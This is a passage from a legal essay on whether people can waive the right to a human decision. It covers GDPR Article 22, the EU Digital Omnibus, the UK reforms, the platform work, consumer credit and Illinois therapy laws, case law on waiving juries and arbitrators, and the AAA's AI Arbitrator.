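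The judgment settles the question of silence in the applicant's favour, but makes it less clear whom she releases by consenting. When she ticks a box on the bank's website, she releases the bank. If a credit bureau has in effect made the decision, it needs an exception too, and her consent covers its scoring only if the consent request mentioned that scoring. The bureau might instead rely on the contract exception, since Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", which could be read to include her contract with the bank.

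The judgment should also worry an applicant who pays extra and waits three days for the loan officer to decide. If he simply follows the bureau's score, that score was already an automated decision about her, made before he opened the file.

### Whether she can sign away the review

Suppose the bank adds a second box, which offers a further discount to customers who accept the system's answer as final. Article 22 does not mention such a promise, but its structure makes it hard to argue that one would be valid, because the safeguards apply precisely when the bank relies on a contract or on consent. If a customer's agreement could also remove the safeguards, banks would ask for both agreements at once, and the paragraph that guarantees human intervention would protect hardly anybody.

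Article 23 of the GDPR supports the same conclusion. It allows the rights in its chapter to be restricted only by legislation that pursues one of a list of public aims, and a private agreement is not legislation. The Irish regulator's page says that the safeguards "may include" human intervention, but the GDPR says "at least", so a bank would be unwise to rely on the weaker phrase.

The applicant may still decline the review, for example if she thinks the system's refusal is fair, but she apparently cannot release the bank in advance from its duty to have a reviewer available. The arguments from accuracy and responsibility supported the same distinction.

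Article 12 of the GDPR also requires organisations to act free of charge on requests under Article 22, unless a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The bank therefore cannot charge an applicant for a human review after a refusal and has to recover the cost from all its customers. Protecting applicants against the system's mistakes does mean that a well-informed applicant cannot buy the cheapest possible decision, as Chwang would object.

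Her consent to an automated decision also does not affect her right to know how the bank reached it, which she needs to know to contest it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. According to Rijo, a company must submit any trade secret claim to the competent authority or court, and may not use it to refuse an answer. Three months after the ruling, an Austrian court applied it and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

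### When her consent counts

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to the ICO, a person giving explicit consent must also expressly confirm it, for example in a written statement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, and the bank must be able to prove that she agreed.

Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is not free if a person has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. A loan applicant can therefore consent to an automated decision only if a loan officer could decide her case instead. Otherwise, she would have to accept the automated decision or do without the loan.

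It is harder to say whether the officer's higher fee is a detriment. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority about tracking on Facebook. It said that users who refuse tracking must be able to get an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In a stricter 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that large platforms will usually not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between paying and being tracked for advertising. Barczentewicz (2026), a critic of the EDPB, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to the opinion because such opinions have no binding legal effect, and that Meta's appeal was still pending in June.

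The comparison somewhat favours the bank, because a loan officer's time costs money in every case, whereas a social network charges to replace advertising revenue. A fee that roughly covers the officer's time is probably lawful, but one designed to push everyone into automated decisions probably isn't, because customers would then have no real alternative.

The bank must also keep its request for consent separate from other matters. A sentence in its standard terms is not enough, for the same reason that a bank cannot create a waiver on a customer's behalf. If the bank makes the loan conditional on consent to something the loan does not require, regulators and courts must take "utmost account" of this when they judge whether the customer consented freely.

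An imbalance of power can also invalidate consent. The preamble mentions public authorities in particular, so a welfare office could rarely rely on a claimant's agreement to an automated decision about her benefits. Regulators are almost as suspicious of consent that employees give to employers. With banks, the imbalance may depend on how easily the customer can refuse. A customer who has fallen behind on her mortgage and wants her bank to reschedule it is in a much weaker position than an applicant who can go to five other lenders, even if they sign identical forms.

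Finally, a loan applicant must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal does not undo what the bank lawfully did beforehand. If the system refuses her loan on Monday and she withdraws her consent on Tuesday, the refusal stands until she contests it. Withdrawal is more useful to a customer whose credit limit the system resets every month, because it takes effect from the next reset.

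A person cannot promise never to withdraw consent, because consent given on those terms would not be valid. European law therefore rejects the arrangement that Chwang defended for the volunteer with the clip on her finger. It also leaves little room for what he called conditioning, because a penalty for withdrawing is a detriment. In Feinberg's terms, the GDPR recognises only the weaker kind of waiver.

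### How a contract can replace consent

None of these tests applies if the bank relies on the contract exception. The applicant only has to ask for a loan, not agree to an automated decision. The bank therefore doesn't need a separate consent box or a loan officer for applicants who refuse, and the applicant has no consent to withdraw. She keeps the right to human review. She has not waived a human first decision, because she never had a claim to one that she could give up.

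Much depends on the word "necessary", which the Working Party read narrowly. An organisation must consider whether it could reach the same goal by an effective but less intrusive method. If it could, the automated decision is not necessary. The Working Party accepted in its guidelines that human involvement can be impractical when there are very many cases, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job.

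On this reading, a bank that employs loan officers can offer the alternative that valid consent requires, but doing so weakens its claim to the contract exception, because it shows that the bank can make loan decisions without relying on the machine alone. A bank that has dismissed all its loan officers will struggle to obtain free consent, but it can argue more plausibly that it has no other way to decide, and so it may not need consent. The contract exception therefore rewards the banks that give their customers the least choice, unless regulators ask whether a bank could reasonably hire someone and not merely whether it has done so.

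### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed to widen the contract exception in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, would have rewritten the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would have allowed decisions based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. An automated decision could have counted as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The proposal kept explicit consent as an exception and did not change the paragraphs on safeguards and sensitive data.

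EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the new wording turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The logical difference is slight, since "only where" still forbids whatever the three exceptions do not cover. The new wording might even have ended the old dispute, because it did not depend on anyone invoking a right. EDRi's more serious objection was that the new contract test would greatly expand companies' discretion. A bank could keep its loan officers for wealthier clients, let software decide everyone else's applications, and still claim that this was necessary for the contract, so it would have no reason to ask anyone for a waiver.

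The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted. Its presidency circulated a first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the draft appeared to have dropped the change to the structure of Article 22, and EDRi welcomed the removal in *The Digital Omnibus*.

Part of the change came back in April, when the presidency of the Council of the EU presented a new version in an explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). This version kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and moved the broader contract test to the preamble. The draft of 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions "unless" one of the three exceptions applies. It keeps explicit consent, the three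 safeguards and the rule on sensitive data. But recital 38 says that a company may decide by solely automated means even if a human could also have made the decision.

Barczentewicz wanted the broader test in the article itself and regrets its move to a recital in the preamble, which can influence interpretation but is not binding. A court deciding whether the bank's system was necessary would probably still give the recital some weight. The May draft also asks the EDPB to specify the criteria for decisions under Article 22, although the EDPB has endorsed the narrow reading of necessity that the recital contradicts. If both provisions became law, banks and their customers could expect several more years of argument over whether a bank that has loan officers needs a customer's consent.

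The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that final negotiations have to wait until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The Parliament seems unlikely to be more generous to banks. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed. In December 2026, Article 22 is therefore still as the EU adopted it in 2016, and the regulators' official view is still the strict reading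 of the contract exception.

### The British alternative

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. *Automated individual decision-making* notes that four new articles, 22A to 22D, have replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which introduced them, a bank no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions if its system uses only ordinary personal data. The bank still needs a general legal basis for using the applicant's data, but she has no right to have a human make the first decision, so she has no such right to waive.

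A British loan applicant can still have the decision reviewed later, and the bank must tell her about the decision and let her make representations. She can ask for a loan officer from the start, but the bank does not have to provide one.

Consent still matters where the system uses sensitive data. If the British bank wants to consider the payments to the cancer clinic, it needs her explicit consent or a basis in substantial public interest, much as an EU bank does. The safeguards apply in this case too, so if she consents, she still gives up only the right to have a human make the first decision.

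The British system is less misleading than a consent box that nobody reads, because it does not imply that customers chose an automated decision. It also serves applicants who want a quick answer at least as well as EU law does. It is worse for an applicant who objects to being judged by a machine at all, because a review comes only after the machine has decided. Under the GDPR she can withhold her consent, and a bank with loan officers must then show why it could not have used one. If the EU adopts recital 38 and courts follow it, she will lose most of that protection in the EU too.

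## Laws under which agreement makes no difference

Under the GDPR, a loan applicant's consent or a contract can allow the first decision to be made without a human. Some other laws require a human to make or review a decision whatever the person concerned agrees to. Three of the five laws in the table are EU directives, which member states must turn into national law.

| Law | What a human must do | Who has the duty | What the law provides on waiver |
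| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France's data protection law of 1978, as amended | Judge a person's behaviour without relying on an automated assessment of her personality | Courts | Nothing; a consent exception covers other decisions only |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Make the decision, or intervene on request if a law allows automation | Police and other criminal justice authorities | Nothing; it has no consent exception |
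| EU Platform Work Directive | Make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract | Digital labour platforms | Nothing |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explain and review a credit assessment on request | Lenders | Consumers may not waive their rights |
| Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy | Conduct therapy and make the therapeutic decisions | Anyone who offers therapy to the public | Nothing; consent counts only for AI support in recorded sessions |

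Four of these laws do not mention waiver. Their drafters may have meant to exclude consent or may not have considered it, and the neighbouring provisions usually show which.

### Reading a law that does not mention waiver

In 2018 the French parliament adapted the 1978 law to the GDPR. Joissains (2018), in *Amendement N° COM-60*, proposed that no court decision may rest on profiling. The next sentence of her amendment banned solely automated decisions in general, with exceptions that included the GDPR's for contract and explicit consent. The Senate's law committee adopted this. A month later Forteza (2018), in *Amendement N° CL104*, proposed narrower wording in another part of the bill, under which a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Article 47 of the law now has much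 the same wording for courts, followed by the exceptions for other decisions. Lawmakers presumably left the consent exception out of the rule for courts on purpose, since they included it in the very next sentence.

The rule for courts also lacks the word "sole", which appears in the rule for other decisions. A judge who carefully considered a personality score and then based his judgment on it would break the rule, even though a human had made the decision. A defendant whom the software rated as harmless could not ask the court to rely on the rating.

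Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Treatment by a chatbot is unlawful even if the client consents to it in writing. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Consent under the Act only allows a therapist who records or transcribes a session to use AI for supporting tasks such as keeping notes. It must be written, informed, specific and revocable, and accepting general terms of use does not count.

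The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) protects people who get their work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It allows unions and employers to agree on arrangements that differ from some of its rules, including those on health and safety and on consulting workers. But collective agreements can only add more specific protection to the rule that a human being must decide on suspensions. Since a union cannot bargain this rule away, a single courier probably cannot waive it by ticking a box.

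California's rules on automated decision technology depend much more on what the individual does. A business that uses such technology for a significant decision about a consumer must generally let her opt out, and if she does nothing, the business may use it to decide. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets her appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. So the business often chooses whether she can have a human make the decision or only review it afterwards.

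California's privacy statute voids any contract term that purports to waive a consumer's rights under the statute, but it allows a consumer to decline to opt out of the sale of her data. The legislature evidently distinguished waiving a right from not using it. The statute exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so these rules will rarely help someone applying to a bank for a loan.

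### Where the state can compel people

Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which the British legislation website reproduces in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law may authorise exceptions, but it must guarantee at least the right to obtain human intervention. The EU adopted the directive together with the GDPR, so its drafters are very unlikely to have left out consent by oversight.

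They explained in the preamble why they generally distrust consent. Police can order people to comply, and someone who has to comply has no free choice, so his agreement should not by itself entitle the police to process his data. In 1981, a committee of the German Constitutional Court gave much the same reason for disregarding consent to a polygraph test.

The weakness is also the same. Suppose a police system could decide tonight whether to release an arrested man, but the officer who would otherwise decide is away until Monday. The man has an excellent reason to prefer the system, and his preference is real even though he is in a cell. EU lawmakers accepted something similar in the same passage of the preamble, which allows member states to provide by law that people may agree to DNA tests, or to electronic tags as part of a sentence. A convict who accepts a tag is under at least as much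 pressure as the man in the cell.

A better justification is that a legislature, rather than an officer and his prisoner, should decide which bargains the police may offer. If a law authorises automated release decisions, the prisoner gets his quick answer and can ask for a human decision if he dislikes it. Without such a law, his signed agreement isn't enough, because only the legislature can release the police from their duty.

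Coercion explains the French rule for courts less well, because that rule also covers civil cases. If two separated parents both ask a judge to settle custody by using software that assesses their personalities, the judge must refuse, even though neither parent is under pressure from the police. The child's interest in a sound decision and the public's interest in judges who reach their own conclusions explain this better, and the parents cannot waive either interest.

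The French legislative record does little to explain why a person's agreement should count with a bank but not in court. The sponsors of another 2018 amendment, in the Assemblée nationale, wrote that it looked like a mere drafting change and was meant to clarify the ban on solely automated decisions and its exceptions. They did not discuss the difference between banks and courts.

### Why a courier cannot agree to automatic suspension

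Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that harms the worker as much. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

In the preamble, the European Union says it distrusts consent because platforms have more power than the people who work through them. These workers often cannot refuse or withdraw consent without damaging their relationship with the platform, so platforms should not rely on consent to process their data. The preamble gives a separate reason for requiring a human decision, which is that losing an account has a serious impact on a worker.

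The GDPR already treats consent as invalid where a person has no real choice, but it also allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. A platform with thousands of couriers could argue that it needs automatic suspensions to run its service, and a courier would then lose his income before he could ask for a human. Article 10 prevents this by requiring a human to make the decision, whatever legal basis the platform relies on.

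EU lawmakers probably required a human to make the first decision here, rather than only review it later as in lending, because a suspended courier immediately loses work he was already doing. A borrower who is refused a loan is no worse off than before she applied. The platform can take up to two weeks to answer a request for review, and the courier may go unpaid during that time. The platform may use a machine for less drastic decisions, such as who gets which delivery, but it must explain the decision if the courier asks.

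The argument from unequal power does not apply to everyone the rule protects. A sought-after freelancer who could easily move to a competitor also gets a human decision, and she cannot trade it for better pay. The directive deliberately covers the self-employed, on the ground that automated systems affect their earnings in a similar way. Still, an exception for workers with strong bargaining power would be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide who qualified. If any worker could opt out, a platform could make opting out a condition of joining. Keeping the rule workable takes little from the freelancer, who loses only the option of letting an automated system suspend her.

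A more practical worry is that the sentence on suspensions does not describe how the human should decide. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. But if an employee approved three hundred suspensions an hour, the courier would be little better off than the loan applicant whose officer presses a button. Regulators can at least impose the same maximum fines as for the most serious breaches of the GDPR, up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

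### Quality, jobs and children in Illinois

The therapy law, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), became a public act and took effect on 1 August 2025. Its stated purpose is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy and to protect consumers from unlicensed or unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Lawmakers therefore treated an AI therapist much as they would a person practising without a licence, and a client's consent does not normally make unlicensed practice lawful.

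Doubts about quality are a good reason to override a client's consent when she cannot judge quality herself, and someone in acute distress is badly placed to assess a therapist. Like the BGH's objection to the polygraph, however, this reason weakens as the evidence improves. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for research, on the ground that studies with proper safeguards can advance knowledge without compromising consumer protection. Better evidence about how well AI therapy works would hardly matter to lawmakers who thought it was wrong in itself.

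Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes two further aims, to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers and to protect vulnerable children. A client cannot waive the therapists' interest in their jobs, but that interest is a poor reason to refuse her, because she would have to give up a treatment she wants for the sake of someone else's income. If she cannot afford a therapist, no therapist loses a customer when she uses AI. The danger to children is a better reason, but an age limit could deal with much of it and leave competent adults free to choose.

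The law still leaves clients some freedom. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The penalty of up to $10,000 per violation falls on the provider, not the client, so a woman who tells a general-purpose chatbot about her divorce commits no offence.

### How little lawmakers relied on dignity

None of these reasons is that a machine's judgment degrades the person being judged. EU lawmakers justified human intervention in lending by citing the "high stakes", since a credit score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a telephone. The preamble to the Consumer Credit Directive mentions dignity, but in a passage about advice for people in debt. The French law is the most likely exception, because its first article says computing must not harm human identity.

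The exceptions in these laws also fit badly with an argument from dignity. A parliament may authorise the police to use automated decisions, and the French amendment let public authorities automate individual administrative decisions without the citizen's consent if they followed certain procedures and used no sensitive data. If being judged by a machine violated a dignity that nobody can give up, it is hard to see how a statute could permit it.

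The Platform Work Directive requires a human to close a courier's account but not to open one. A defender of dignity could answer that it is degrading to be dismissed by a machine but not to be hired by one. That would fit the rule for platforms, and perhaps the French rule for courts, since judges condemn people. It would not explain why someone refused a loan by a bank gets only a later review.

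Unequal power and the interests of other people explain more of the pattern. The police, a platform and a lender would each write the terms of any waiver they asked for, and each would save money or trouble by getting one. Lawmakers can act on either reason without believing that the person subject to the decision is wrong to prefer a machine.

### The loan applicant's position since November 2026

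The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive changes what a bank can ask of a loan applicant. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). It covers ordinary consumer loans but not mortgages or business loans.

Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives loan applicants a right to human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether they can repay. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses them, it must tell them that it relied on automated processing and how they can contest the result.

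Article 43 also bars consumers from waiving their rights under the directive, and lenders from using the wording of their agreements to get round its rules. The ban on waivers expressly rules out a discount for accepting the system's answer as final, which the GDPR rules out only by implication. A bank that relabelled the review as an optional premium service would probably be circumventing the rules.

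The right to a review also arises more easily than under the GDPR, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, not rely on it alone. An applicant whose loan officer merely copied the credit bureau's score can therefore ask for a review without proving that the score determined the decision.

She may still choose the instant decision. The directive does not require a human to decide first, so the GDPR's rules on consent and contracts continue to govern that choice. She is also free not to request a review. In Hohfeld's terms, her right to demand a review is a power, and she cannot waive it.

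The ban on waiver covers every right in the directive, including the right to a free repayment table, so it does not reflect any special suspicion of machines. The same lawmakers gave borrowers at least three days to compare insurance offers linked to a loan, but let them sign sooner if they explicitly ask to. The human review needs no such exception, because it cannot delay anything unless the applicant requests it.

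A review does not guarantee her a loan. The bank may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay. This rule is meant to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. She cannot release the bank from it, and even a sympathetic reviewer must follow it. The reviewer can, however, correct an assessment that confused her with someone else or overlooked part of her income.

In one respect, the directive gives her less choice than the GDPR did. Lenders may not use health data or other sensitive data to assess creditworthiness, so the bank can no longer consider her payments to a cancer clinic, even with her explicit consent. This is good for most patients, because a bank cannot press them to reveal an illness. But suppose she missed several payments two years ago because of chemotherapy, and has since recovered. She has a right to give the reviewer her point of view, but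 the assessment may not include information about her health. The reviewer therefore seems obliged to hear her explanation and then disregard it, and she would be better off if she could waive the ban on using health data.

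## Waiving a judge, a jury or a human arbitrator

Courts let people replace one kind of decision-maker with another long before computers existed. A defendant may waive a jury, and two companies may take a dispute to an arbitrator, a private individual whose decision binds them both. Judges have attached conditions to these choices, and lawmakers could apply similar conditions to a loan applicant who wants a machine to decide. It is less certain whether the precedents would let her waive human involvement altogether.

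### The European test for waiving a fair trial

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The article does not mention waiver, so the European Court of Human Rights has worked out the rules. It gave the usual test in *Sejdovic v. Italy* (2006). Ismet Sejdovic was the suspect in a fatal shooting in Rome in 1992. The police could not find him, so a court tried him in his absence and sentenced him to more than twenty-one years in prison. German police arrested him in 1999. Italy argued that he had given up his right to attend the trial by going into hiding.

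In Sejdovic v. Italy, the European Court of Human Rights held that a person may waive the guarantees of a fair trial of his own free will, expressly or by his conduct. But the waiver must be unequivocal, have minimum safeguards proportionate to its importance, and not conflict with any important public interest. Someone who waives a right by his conduct must also have been able to foresee the consequences. Italy could not show that Sejdovic had known enough about the charges, so the court found no waiver.

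Article 6 governs courts, not a bank's lending decisions, but the test is easy to apply by analogy. A loan applicant who fills in a web form without knowing that a machine will decide has not unequivocally waived anything. The public-interest condition, which has no counterpart in the GDPR's consent exception, would let a court reject even a free and well-informed waiver for the sake of other people.

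The waiver in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009) was express, and the law offered the defendant a lighter sentence in return. Franco Scoppola, who had killed his wife, asked for Italy's summary procedure, in which a single judge decides in private, mostly on the evidence already in the file. When he chose it, the procedure reduced a life sentence to thirty years, which the judge imposed in November 2000. A decree that came into force on the day of the judgment restored life imprisonment for cases as grave as his, and an appeal court sentenced him to life.

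The Strasbourg judges accepted the waiver, although Scoppola had made it to get a much shorter sentence. They ruled against Italy for changing the terms afterwards, because a state may not unilaterally reduce the benefits it has attached to a waiver. A bank would be doing much the same if it offered a customer a discount for accepting a machine's decision, then cancelled the discount after the customer had accepted. Since 2019 Italy has not allowed the summary procedure for crimes punishable by life imprisonment, so a defendant in Scoppola's position can no longer make this bargain.

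The right to an impartial judge is harder to waive than the right to a public hearing. In *Pfeifer and Plankl v. Austria* (1992), two of the trial judges had worked on the investigation, which disqualified them under Austrian law. A judge asked Pfeifer, in his lawyer's absence, whether he objected, and he did not. The Strasbourg court held that this waiver had no effect, because a layman could not fully appreciate the legal question and because the proper composition of a court is too important to depend on the parties alone.

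*Suovaniemi and Others v. Finland* (1999) had a different outcome because it concerned arbitration. The applicants, who had a lawyer, knew of reasons to doubt an arbitrator's impartiality but accepted him during the proceedings. The court enforced that choice but did not decide whether anyone could make it in an ordinary court. It also said that people who choose arbitration do not necessarily give up every protection in Article 6, so the validity of a waiver may depend on which protection is waived. In *Tabbane v. Switzerland* (2016), the court accepted a contract clause in which a businessman had given up any appeal against a future award. Commercial parties can therefore waive most of a later review, but the EU's consumer credit rules do not allow a borrower to do so.

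### The skater who had no other way to compete

All of this assumes the person chose freely. *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018) concerned two athletes who had lost before the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer whom Chelsea had dismissed after he tested positive for cocaine, had to pay the club more than €17 million. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had received a two-year ban for suspicious blood values.

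Pechstein's international federation let skaters compete only if they accepted arbitration. The Strasbourg court held that she had not accepted the clause freely, because refusing it would have meant giving up earning her living from her sport at professional level. Mutu had not shown that he was in the same position, since football's rules left players and clubs some choice about where to take their disputes. He had chosen arbitration freely, but he had not unequivocally given up his right to impartial arbitrators, because he had tried to have one of them removed.

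The court held that the arbitrators had to give Pechstein the protections of Article 6, because she had not freely waived them, and that they had violated the article by refusing her a public hearing. It did not conclude that an ordinary judge should have heard her case. By five votes to two, it rejected the complaints that the arbitrators lacked independence and impartiality.

This is a useful model for automated decisions. If a person had no real choice about the decider, a court can require the safeguards without abolishing the arrangement. Britain's guaranteed review of automated loan decisions works roughly this way. The model has limits, though. Pechstein's ban stood, and she received €8,000 in compensation for the missing public hearing.

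### Giving up an American jury

American courts once doubted that a defendant could give up even one juror. In *Cancemi v. People* (1858), a man on trial for murder in New York had agreed to continue with eleven jurors. The state's highest court overturned his conviction, partly because the public also has an interest in how the state takes away a citizen's life or liberty. The judges added that if a defendant could give up one juror, they saw no good reason he could not give up eleven.

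The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Patton v. United States* (1930). Patton and others were on trial for conspiring to bribe a federal prohibition agent when a juror fell ill. Both sides agreed to continue with the remaining eleven, who convicted the defendants. On appeal, the defendants argued that they had had no power to agree to this. The court treated the agreement as equivalent to giving up the jury entirely, which it held they could have done. It reasoned that the Constitution's framers had meant the jury mainly as a protection for the accused, not as a part of the structure of government that no individual could alter. Earlier judges, it said, had tried to protect accused people from their own concessions because the accused could not testify, often had no lawyer and faced savage penalties for minor crimes, but those conditions no longer existed.

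Under Patton, a defendant can waive a jury only with express and intelligent consent, and only if the prosecution and the judge also agree. The judge must consider each request properly and be more cautious the more serious the charge.

In *Singer v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the prosecution's power to veto a defendant's waiver of a jury. Mortimer Singer, accused of defrauding amateur songwriters by post, offered to do without a jury to shorten the trial. The judge was willing but the prosecution refused, and a jury convicted him on 29 of 30 counts. In upholding the conviction, the court said that being able to waive a constitutional right does not ordinarily give a defendant "the right to insist upon the opposite of that right". For instance, a defendant who may give up a public trial cannot demand a secret one. The court found that Singer had suffered no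 injustice, since he had received the kind of trial the Constitution promised him. It left open a possible exception for defendants with compelling reasons to think that a jury could not try them fairly.

The distinction matters to an applicant who distrusts the only loan officer in town. Even if the law lets her release the bank from its duty to have a human decide, she still has to see the officer if the bank has no automated system or prefers not to use it on her. She would need a separate right to a decision by machine, such as the one Lobel proposes, and an argument for the power to waive does not establish that right. Singer's exception suggests that such a right would be easiest to justify if she could show that the officer was prejudiced against her, because sending her to him would not give her the fair treatment that the right to a human decision is meant to provide.

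Whether a waiver is valid can depend on when a person agrees to it. In *Grafton Partners v. Superior Court* (2005), California's highest court refused to enforce a contract clause that waived a jury before any dispute existed, because the state's statute on jury waivers did not provide for one made so early. Yet California courts enforce clauses that send future disputes to arbitration. The difference comes from which statutes the legislature had passed. It is odd in principle, since a person who signs an arbitration clause gives up a judge as well as a jury.

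### How the AI arbitrator works

Arbitration is where a machine has come closest to replacing a judge. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation administering private disputes since 1926, opened its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system was at first available only for construction disputes between two parties willing to argue only in writing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

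The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and its website, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the procedure:

1. The claimant files online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee. The other party then has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and a case that falls under an ordinary AAA clause goes to ordinary arbitration.
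2. The parties take turns to submit evidence and arguments, with ten business days for each submission.
3. The system summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law, and sets out a timeline and the main issues. The parties correct its summaries and comment on them.
4. The system writes up the key issues for a human arbitrator, who edits them. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
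5. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

The system also picks the human arbitrator who will check its work, choosing from the association's list. The association must replace the arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

By choosing this process, the parties consent to have the system make "a preliminary decision in the case", which the human reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The words "revising as needed" were not in the original version, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), in which the human was only "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the decision. The association's website goes further than either version, stating that the tool does not make case decisions on its own.

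On paper, then, the parties do not waive a human decision. The arbitrator has full authority to reach a different outcome, and if she uses her judgment, the award is a human decision that a machine helped to prepare. But the parties cannot easily tell whether she did, because they see only the signed award, not the system's analysis of the issues or its draft. She has five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, which is enough to read a small file carefully but leaves little time to start again. If the association showed the parties the draft alongside the award, they could see what its reviewers change.

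The parties do give up some control over the case. It can return to ordinary arbitration only if both parties agree or the association decides that it should. After signing the award, the arbitrator may correct clerical errors and miscalculations but may not reconsider the merits. In an ordinary loan decision, the applicant can ask for a human after the machine has given its answer, whereas here the human is involved before the award is issued. Afterwards the parties can turn only to a judge, who has narrow powers to set the award aside. Parties who are nervous about this can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

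Few people have wanted to try the system. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that it had issued no awards by March, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The party that owes money often doesn't share the claimant's wish for a quick decision.

The lack of awards also makes the association's figures hard to interpret. Its website cites "early results" in which cases were 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less, and Quinn Emanuel quoted much the same figures in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association said in February that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a saving of at least 40 per cent. If both parties used all the time the rules allow, a case would take about nine weeks even without the stage for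 comments. The shorter estimate therefore assumes that parties file early, or is measured from a later starting point.

Mayer Brown quotes an AAA official saying that "no one can force you to do it". That is true of a building contractor, who can refuse and get a traditional arbitrator. But the association told Bloomberg Government that it expects to extend the system to consumer and employment disputes. The current rule lets the responding party refuse after the dispute has begun. Unless the association kept that rule and extended it to employees who bring claims, an employee whose contract already named the AI Arbitrator would be in a position more like Pechstein's.

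### Laws on who may arbitrate

In some countries, parties cannot appoint a machine as their arbitrator even if both want to. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) points to Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, under which only a natural person may act as an arbitrator. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands have similar rules. The drafters had companies in mind. If French parties name a company as arbitrator, the company may organise the arbitration, but a human must decide the case. The rule also excludes machines, but its history doesn't show that anyone considered whether parties should be free to choose one.

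Since 2019, another French law has barred online conciliation, mediation and arbitration services from relying solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. A service that uses any such processing must tell the parties and obtain their express consent, but consent cannot make a fully automated service lawful. Under the GDPR's consent exception, a loan applicant in France may consent to a fully automated decision on her loan, but she may not consent to fully automated online arbitration of her dispute with the lender. One defence of this difference is that she can still sue or go elsewhere after a loan refusal, whereas an arbitration award usually ends the matter.

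California followed in 2026 with a broader ban. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool, and makes no exception for parties who consent. The Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to none. The governor signed it on 30 September, and new Californian laws normally take effect the following January. Before it was signed, the Daily Journal warned that it would make the AAA's system virtually unusable in the state.

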